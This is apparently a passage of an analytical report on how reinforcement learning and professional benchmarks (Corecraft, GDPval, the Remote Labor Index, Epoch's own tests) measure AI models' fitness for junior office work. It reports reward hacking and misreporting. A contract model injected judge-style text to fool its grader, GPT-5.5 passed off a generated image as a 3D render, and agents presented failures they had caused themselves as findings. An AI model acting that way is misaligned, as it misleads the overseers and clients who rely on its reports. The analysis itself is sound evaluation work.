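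Mehta and colleagues ran every Toolathlon task three times. The number of tasks the model solved at least once (pass@3) rose from 32 to 38, while the number it solved all three times (pass^3) rose from 10 to 19, so most of the improvement was in consistency. They credit the transfer to the variety of the tasks, the expert rubrics and the realism of the firm. But they trained only one model and never trained it on a simplified Corecraft for comparison, so nobody knows which of these mattered, if any.

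### What the leading models got wrong

Surge also gave an enlarged set of Corecraft tasks to the leading models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.8% and GPT-5.2 passed 29.7%. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returns at most ten results, and GPT-5.2 had entered that limit itself. It got ten orders, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

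In an example from Surge AI, Gemini 3 Flash had to determine whether a customer could still return a computer. The shop accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, but the order record gave no delivery date. Gemini apparently took one from the shipment number, ship-251105-676, and drafted an email refusing the return as too late. Another tool would have shown that the parcel arrived on 13 November, eight days after the date Gemini used, so the customer could still return the computer. GPT-5.2 was asked to check whether a customer qualified for a loyalty tier and, if she did not, to find products for a promotional email. It correctly determined that she qualified, but then made 11 more tool calls and wrote the email anyway.

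None of these tasks needed specialist knowledge. The models had the right tools but failed to notice that information was missing or that a condition did not apply. Noticing such things is much of what a supervisor teaches a trainee in the first few weeks. The refused return would be hard to catch because the email gives a plausible date and nothing in it shows that the date is a guess.

Corecraft scores have risen quickly since early 2026, when the best result on Surge AI's *Leaderboards* was 42.6%, from GPT-5.2 at its highest setting. On the leaderboards published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a family of tests built from professional assignments, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 80.5% of Corecraft tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon each pass 77.4%. Surge had already added tasks once by early 2026, so later changes to the test could explain part of the rise. It is also unclear from the scores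 how much of the rise came from RL.

Leaderboard scores suggest that skill at one kind of workplace task may not transfer to another. Inkling 2 Small passes 71.8% of Corecraft's customer-support tasks, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 70.8%. But it scores only 1.7% on Surge AI's legal assignments, compared with Sonnet's 26.8%, and 13.8% on the finance assignments, compared with 40.5%. Training on environments like Corecraft could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the two models. Either way, a firm could not infer from a model's customer-support score how well it would do legal work.

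### Insurance queries, contracts and banking tasks

Scale AI, another supplier of training data, has trained models on work from two of its clients. The first, described in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025), is a global insurance company whose staff ask questions about its financial data. The model had to turn each question into a database query, and a program compared the query's result with the right one. After training on 506 examples written by experts, the model's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 40.6%, which still leaves about three in five queries wrong. (The post's summary gives the trained model's accuracy as 46.9%.) A much larger open model without this training scored 21.9%.

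The other client was a law firm. Lawyers wrote and checked about 4,000 questions and answers on 30 contracts, and the model searched each contract with three tools before answering. The best trained model scored 83.6%, against 79.6% for GPT-5. Chan and colleagues also included questions whose answers were not in the contract. Their model identified 79% of these as unanswerable, while GPT-5 identified 51% and made up answers to the rest. A version trained to imitate example answers identified only 5%, possibly because only 5% of its examples were unanswerable. It is encouraging for junior work that RL taught a model to report missing information.

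*Training the Next Generation of Enterprise Agents* (Jenks and Denton, 2025), an earlier and more promotional post from Scale, reported a gain of up to 31 points from RL on an internal test, compared with 12 from supervised training. Scale's results suggest that a firm with a few hundred or a few thousand checked examples of one task can get a much better model for that task, but none of them concern transfer to other tasks.

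Mercor, which also sells expert-written tasks, covered a wider range of work. Its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports RL on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 16.11% to 27.29% on 480 held-out tasks. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor replaced the office tools with a system in which the model works entirely through code and files. The model also improved on a test of command-line work.

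Before training, the engineers read through failed attempts and found that many failures came from the software around the model. A PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing such faults raised a smaller model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%, roughly what Mercor would have expected from one pass of training. A firm can therefore remove some of a model's errors by fixing its tools, without any RL.

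Surge's second experiment gives the broadest evidence of transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and browsers, but no software engineering. The model initially rarely solved any of the tasks, even in four attempts, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, then used RL on the same tasks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on held-out office tasks, from 22.2% to 31.8% on Toolathlon, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software.

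On the software tasks, the share of attempts in which the model properly tested its own changes also rose, from 37.5% to 73.3%, although no part of the reward was for testing. Checking one's work is useful in almost any office job, and the argument about junior jobs depends on this kind of transfer. But the result comes from a single run, and the model had first been trained to imitate a stronger one, so the increase can't all be attributed to RL.

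A second and third pass through the same 363 tasks made the model worse, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to too little variety. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents do better in unfamiliar environments after training in several others, whether in sequence or mixed together. Both results support the view of Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize that RL needs many more environments. The gains so far are much smaller than the jump they predict, but the experiments also used far fewer tasks than they call for.

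Higher success rates can also come with much longer responses. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trained an agent on everyday requests such as placing an order or moving money between accounts. The agent's success rate in training rose from about 0.48 to 0.55, while its average response grew from 1,000 to more than 5,000 tokens as it learned to inspect each application before acting.

### Following instructions

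Requests at work usually have constraints, such as a word limit, a template or a list of people to leave out. A program can check the simplest of these. The standard test, IFEval, uses 25 types of constraint, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had mostly learned those 25 types. They built a new test, IFBench, with 58 new ones, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

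Pyatkin and colleagues then used RL to train models on a separate set of 29 constraint types and those from IFEval, checking each with a short program. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraints it had not been trained on. Training on requests with up to five or six constraints worked best, though the tests use at most three per request. *VerIF* (2025) also found improvement on constraint types outside its training set, though less than on those in it.

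The same training made the answers worse in other ways. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of responses, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One overtrained model received a flower shop pricing problem with instructions to use certain words, highlight some sections and write at least 972 words. Its response kept repeating the required words in bold and did not mention the flowers.

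To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model of the kind used in instruction tuning. An answer that met a constraint earned an extra point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point if not. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost. They consider this a good balance, but for a firm that needs both strict compliance and a sensible answer, it looks more like an unsolved trade-off, at least in a model this small.

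Most workplace instructions are harder to check than a word count. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models to follow such instructions with a method called RIFL. People write rubrics for a set of requests, and one model learns from these to write rubrics for new requests. Another model learns to grade answers against a rubric, and its grades become the reward. After this training, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 points on a new test of difficult instructions. This modest gain shows that the reward doesn't have to come from a program.

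Training for reasoning can weaken instruction-following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds constraints to mathematics problems, and found that models often followed the constraints less well after reasoning-oriented training, whether supervised or by RL. Longer reasoning also tended to reduce compliance. A likely reason is that the reward depends only on the answer, so ignoring a request to reply in one sentence doesn't lower it.

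Reasoning itself probably does not weaken instruction-following. Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason before answering and rewarded them for meeting constraints. These models did better on IFBench than models that had gone through instruction tuning first (54.1% for one based on Llama 3.1, against 44.6% for Tülu). Together, the two studies suggest that RL strengthens the skills it rewards and can weaken others. A developer who wants a model to solve the problem and follow the house style therefore has to reward both.

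The best models of late 2026 are much better at following instructions, but still far from dependable. On ComplexConstraints, where instructions depend on one another and some apply only under certain conditions, the top score on Surge AI's leaderboards is 73.7%. HANDBOOK.md is closer to the first month of a job. Surge AI wrote 65 tasks in which an agent must follow a long company handbook while working through email, chat and spreadsheets. One rule, for example, requires a manager's approval in a particular channel for any expense above $5,000. Three models are tied for first place at 52.3%.

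### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about what RL does to a model when its score goes up. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL by letting them try each problem many times. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more at least once when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had lost some rare solutions.

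A team at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) that earlier runs were too short. After more than 2,000 training steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, their small model solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. Cheng and colleagues' results fit both accounts, since RL usually narrowed the range of problems their model could ever solve but widened it on a planning puzzle.

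Nobody can observe an ability directly. A model might succeed after a thousand failures, and one success in a thousand attempts at a question with a short numerical answer may be a guess. In office work, abilities and habits are even harder to tell apart. In Surge's second experiment, the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, which could reflect a new ability or a changed habit. On a similar task, updating a library catalogue, Surge AI reports that the untrained model gathered the right evidence but stopped without writing the file, even though it was able to write files. The reward also gave weak attempts up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, so Mehta and colleagues accept that some of the gain may come from trying harder.

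The improvement in software repair supports the same conclusion. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that the training made the model apply knowledge from pretraining more reliably, since the office tasks contained no code repositories.

For a firm, more frequent success may be nearly as valuable as a new ability. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on every task in a set before training, and after training it succeeds 95% of the time on three-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest. In three attempts at each task, the untrained model will solve about 66% of the tasks at least once, but only 2.7% all three times. The trained model will solve only 60% at least once, but 51% all three times. A manager can give the trained model three-fifths of the work, provided someone can tell in advance which tasks those are.

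New abilities would help with the other two-fifths. If Yue and colleagues are right, RL alone can't provide them. Developers would then need more pretraining or good attempts for the model to imitate, like those Surge took from a stronger model in its second experiment. If *ProRL* is right, longer and more varied RL might be enough. The dispute therefore matters mostly for how many junior tasks RL can reach, and less for whether it can make a model dependable at some of them.

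### Meeting the check and missing the purpose

The flower-shop answer is a case of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check but not its purpose. The model need not intend to cheat. If some of its attempts happen to score well by exploiting a weakness in the check, training makes similar attempts more likely, just as it does with good work.

In one task from Scale's contract project, the model had to name the documents that someone had reviewed in preparing a contract. The correct answer listed five, including a compliance report and an audit protocol. The model replied that the contract contained no such list. It then added a separate paragraph, formatted like part of the judge's instructions, stating that the user's question was unanswerable. The judge, GPT-4.1, accepted this and gave a high reward.

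Chan and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to block the trick and scored the models again. The model's score after 100 training steps fell from 71% under the old instructions to 56% under the new ones, and its score after 300 steps fell from 90% to 32%. Scores hardly changed for models that had not trained against the old judge (GPT-5 went from 76% to 73%), so the new judge was not simply stricter with every model. Between steps 100 and 300, the model had become much worse at the job while its reward kept rising.

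Precise tasks leave less room for this. In the invoice example, a program compares the ledger with the correct postings, which are hard to get right without doing the work. Even with precise tasks, the designer has to reward the right thing. In an early version of Surge's second experiment, the model earned rewards for parts of an attempt, and it learned to do well on those parts instead of finishing the task.

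Now suppose the task is to write a covering note to help a manager decide what to do about the two disputed invoices. An expert might list the supplier's name, the amounts, a polite tone and a recommended next step as grading criteria. A note can meet all four and still bury the one fact the manager needs. The expert can add a criterion for that, but over thousands of attempts, RL will tend to find another omission. The vaguer the request, the more of its purpose the list misses. Criteria such as "clear" or "professional" also depend on the judge's taste, so if the judge overrates confident, polished writing, the model will learn to write that way.

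Corecraft's rubrics avoid some of this by checking for specific facts. Mehta and colleagues argue that such narrow criteria make the judge more reliable, but they don't report how often the judge agreed with a human marker. Their judge also scored the final response, which can describe a refund correctly even if the agent never issued it. The second Surge experiment used programs to inspect the finished files, which is safer when the work produces something a program can check.

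Reward hacking also makes residual error hard to measure, because a developer who tests a model with the same judge that trained it will count tricks that earn high marks as successes. After 300 steps, Scale's model had an error rate of 10% when graded by the original judge and 68% when graded by the new one.

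## Tests of finished work against professional standards

Because a model can learn what an automated judge rewards, several groups have asked professionals to grade its finished work instead. The scores vary widely, even for a single model. In results published between April and July 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat an experienced professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval and on 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both figures can be accurate because the two tests contain different kinds of work and define success differently.

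### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to sample ordinary computer work from across the US economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the tasks are digital. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

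People in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 years on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product the expert delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a set of replies to customers. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

The scores came from a subset of 220 tasks. Another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked several unlabelled deliverables, one from a person and the rest from models. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its name.

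In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement doesn't identify the graders. If they were experts, as in 2025, the best score rose 37 percentage points within about a year.

A model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If graders called 30% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, it would score 65%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which means graders preferred the expert's version in only 15.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 therefore won more comparisons than it lost, unless about 70% or more were ties.

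Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for failures like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including a little under 2% that were catastrophic. These figures are more useful to a supervisor than the win rate, but OpenAI's April announcement does not include them for GPT-5.5.

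Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 omitted required content in 5.4% of its deliverables and made factual errors in 2.2%. It also lost because of how its files looked. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared once the researchers told it to convert its files to images and check them. It then looked at its own files in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five points. As with Mercor's faulty tools, the fix required no further training.

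OpenAI has since stopped listing this measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead gives ratings on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis and graded by a model. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which estimates how often one competitor will beat another. Claude Fable 5 has 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, the 266-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 means that the grading model would prefer Fable 5's work about 82% of the time. The ratings don't measure how often an expert would prefer either model's work to a professional's, so they can't extend the series that runs from 47.6% to 84.9%.

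The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes neither measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on the GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. That makes it quicker to finish, but the number of turns doesn't measure whether a client would accept the result.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI bought most of the projects from people who had completed them for clients on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The 358 freelancers they recruited averaged 2,341 hours of work and 89 completed jobs on the platform. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours.

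The projects include some data analysis and web development, but many are in design, architecture, 3D modelling, animation and audio. In one, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and the freelancer must deliver a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. Another is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voice-over that the client supplies.

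Trained evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's. They pass it only if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but abandoned rubrics because a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. The rubric for a covering note has the same weakness.

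Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is limited evidence of careful marking because almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Outsiders can also check little, because the developers keep 230 of the projects private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, has the label "Not enough info" instead of a verdict.

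When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Some early reports gave 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so the best current models can probably do better.

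Some of the increase came from a better setup. The newer models worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played the client, checking each draft against the brief and returning it for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that this improved the results. A firm can use the same setup, so the 15.8% is a fair measure of what it could automate, but the figure doesn't isolate how much the models themselves improved or how much RL contributed.

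The Center also published examples of the work, including three from Fable 5, all of which it said a client would reject. The ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 did something worse on an architecture project, where the client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would produce that picture from the 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead.

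### Errors of automated judges

Human evaluation on this scale is slow, so the Center tried to replace it with an automated judge. The judge is an agent, built on a leading model, that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the work from four earlier models, and the Center set a single pass mark so that the judge passed about the same share of that work. The Center then used the judge to grade work by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

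| Model | Humans passed | Judge passed | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3× |

At these rates, the judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while humans passed 15. Even if the judge's passes included all 15 that humans passed, the other 28 were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 passes were wrong.

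The Center's explanation is that the judge has to operate professional software to inspect this work properly, which is among the things agents do worst. The bathroom picture is convincing unless the judge opens the 3D project and looks at the geometry. Earlier models' mistakes were probably visible without this kind of inspection, which would explain why the pass mark worked for them. As models get better at making work look finished, more of the remaining faults are in places the judge doesn't check.

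The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer can use it to find out whether a new model beats the old one. But a firm deciding how much work to hand over needs the actual pass rate, which the judge got wrong by a factor of two or three.

This failure differs from the one in Scale's contract project, where the model had trained against its judge and learned to fool it. Polished work was enough to fool the Center's judge, which had no previous exposure to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. There is no sign that either model had trained against it.

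GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This gap is small, but the grader's extra errors would inflate a model's score if they mostly favoured the model instead of falling evenly and largely cancelling out. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own responses, and they do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The reliability of GPT-5.5's 84.9% score therefore depends partly on whether experts or the automated grader judged the comparisons.

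### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has twice tried to automate its own jobs. In one attempt, in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his regular tasks and described the exercise in *How close is AI to taking my job?* The agents failed all of the tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

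Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. The rubrics used the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much each model could write, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake with its incomplete list of orders in Surge's computer shop, where it also treated a problem it had created as a fact about the world. A supervisor who read only the final report would probably miss either mistake.

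The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one from the same assignment. Models also proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

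Models that score 65% may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. The number of criteria also affects how often a model completes a task in full. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each independently with probability 0.65, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93% of the time. In practice, a good attempt tends to meet many criteria together, so full marks are more common than this calculation implies, but still less common than the average score suggests.

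The same arithmetic means that progress could look sudden to an employer. Raising the rate on each criterion from 93% to 99% would raise the share of finished tasks from about half to 90%. Fable 5.1 can already make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the test hard, so the 65% figure understates how much of Epoch's routine work they can handle.

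A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested the two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are weak evidence about offices in general. But they resemble the situation of a new hire, who gets a login and some old examples and has to work out the rest, more closely than most tests do.

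### Software changes, long workflows and office files

FrontierCode, a software benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the people who maintain a project would accept a change into their software, which is a stricter standard than passing automated tests. Code can pass every test and still duplicate existing functions or ignore the project's conventions. Before running GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1, OpenAI told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup, reuse suitable utilities and follow established conventions, which is roughly what a senior programmer tells a new one.

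Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of that version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%. Fable 5 scores 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses automated tests to grade solutions. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter standard, but it fits the view that passing tests is easier than satisfying a maintainer. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

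Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% and Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, but scores depend heavily on how someone runs the test. OpenAI's tables give the same model, Claude Fable 5, 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models had scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested them in more than 50 industries. This was apparently the same exam, yet OpenAI published a score above 50% on it that month. Different models, settings or scoring rules could explain the gap, so a score on this exam means little without details of all three.

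Artificial Analysis runs another test of realistic office tasks, AA-Briefcase, which rates models against one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating for presentation but ranked below Fable 5 overall. A manager who judges models by how their documents look may therefore choose the wrong one. GDPval's graders noticed a similar split in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and formatting and GPT-5 did best on following instructions.

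### Why one model scores 6% and 85%

GPT-5.5 has taken several of these tests, as well as two that OpenAI uses internally.

| Test | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Investment banking models (OpenAI, internal) | 88.5% |
| GDPval | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 46.9% |
| Management consulting (OpenAI, internal) | 31.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% |

Differences in the work tested probably explain the largest part of this range. GDPval covers occupations that mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks, such as writing, web search and administration, as common to many professions. They consider design and media work closer to what clients buy from freelancers. GDPval's mix is closer to most junior office jobs, so its score is more relevant to a trainee in an accounts department, while the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to a junior animator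 or architectural assistant.

Benchmarks differ on whether models do worse on longer tasks. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models can't yet properly transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

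The tests also define success differently. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, whereas an employer has to decide whether a piece of work is usable. Work can lose the comparison and still be usable, as the second look at GPT-5's losses showed. GPT-5 won or tied only 39% of the time, but about 82% of its work was usable if every deliverable that won or tied was fit for use. A document may also beat the expert's version and still need correction before it goes to a client. The Remote Labor Index requires work to both match the freelancer's and satisfy the client, which lowers its score.

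Partial credit raises scores. The leading models on Epoch's test scored 65% by meeting some of the criteria on tasks they did not complete to Epoch's standard. Under the all-or-nothing rule Surge used for the computer shop, they would have scored close to zero.

GDPval's requests normally contain everything the model needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on versions cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this skill, because its developers made sure that each brief was complete and excluded projects that required talking to a client. Missing context therefore can't explain the low scores on that test. But managers rarely write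 down everything they want, which is a reason to expect any model to do worse in an office than on either test.

### Experts as the standard for junior work

None of these tests compares models with juniors. GDPval's experts average 14 years in their occupations, the freelancers had completed dozens of jobs, and Epoch applied the standard it sets for its staff. The tests therefore understate how well models compare with junior employees. If a first-year analyst would win or tie a quarter of the comparisons against GDPval's experts, Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% in 2025, would have been well ahead of the analyst while still short of the experts. A quarter is only a guess, because nobody has graded trainees' work in the same way.

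A high score against experts is therefore stronger evidence that residual error will fall to a junior's level than a low score is that it will not. GPT-5.5 very likely produces better documents than most beginners when the instructions are complete. It fails 94% of freelance projects, but this does not show that a beginner would do better, since many beginners would also fail to design the ring or animate the advertisement.

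The comparison also puts models at a disadvantage because Epoch allowed one attempt and no human help. A manager expects to send back a trainee's first draft, so "rejected or revised" would describe much of the work that new employees hand in. A model in an office could respond to comments as a trainee does, and the Remote Labor Index's critic loop suggests that revision helps even when the comments come from another model.

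Other features of the tests favour the models. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. A junior spends much of the week on such tasks and gets better at them with practice. Experts with 14 years in the same job also chose which past work to submit, and would have had little reason to include the messy minor tasks given to the newest person on the team. A fairer test would give the same incomplete request to models and first-year employees, let both ask questions and revise once, and have a supervisor mark the results without knowing who produced them.

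## How often models fail on repeated and long tasks

A supervisor who has seen a model reconcile one folder of invoices correctly still has to decide how closely to check the next fifty. The model's average test score is of limited help because it doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time, whether long jobs are riskier than short ones, or whether the model will report that something went wrong. All three affect premise 4, which requires a model's residual error to fall to a junior employee's level.

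### Eight successes in a row

Over k attempts, pass@k is the chance of at least one success and pass^k the chance that all succeed. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them are correct, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With five correct attempts out of six, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six include a success. But pass^4 is only 33%, because five of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the failure. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can run automated tests on every attempt and keep the one that works, while pass^k matters to a firm that posts whatever the model produces first, day after day.

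Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts. If its failures are random, the chance of eight successes in a row on a task (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, pass^8 is 90%.

Consistent failures are easier for a manager to handle than random ones, provided someone knows which tasks to keep away from the model. Random failures are easier to detect by repeating the task, though. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, two independent attempts will include exactly one failure 18% of the time, and the supervisor will know to check when the two ledgers don't match. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the ledgers match and the repetition seems to confirm the error.

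### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Current models show some of each pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in surface details such as names, layout or clause order. Each model answered every question six times.

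The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers. The average for the same five models was 86%. The fourth column below, calculated from the single-try scores, shows how often a model would answer one question correctly four times if failures were random.

| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 if random | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
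|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the second pattern. If it gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. Other models are more mixed. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions the model never got right, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

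Repeatable failures help a manager only if someone can tell which tasks cause them. Failing one question in a family of four was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. Among the top 12 models, the trouble was confined to one question in most families with any failure. Office tasks seldom repeat exactly. The next invoice from the same supplier might have its columns in a different order. A model could post fifty of these invoices correctly, with no sign of trouble, and then fail on the fifty-first however many times it tried.

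Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning made Gemini 4 Carbon far more consistent on arithmetic and rule-following, raising its 16-answer score from 55% to 98%, but raised its score on visual questions only from 67% to 70%. Paying for more reasoning can therefore make results more consistent for a firm with typed records, but it probably won't help much if the firm works from photographs of receipts.

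These percentages don't measure error rates in everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the exam concentrates on questions that models tend to get wrong. It also consists of single questions, with no tools and no long sequence of actions.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability in agents

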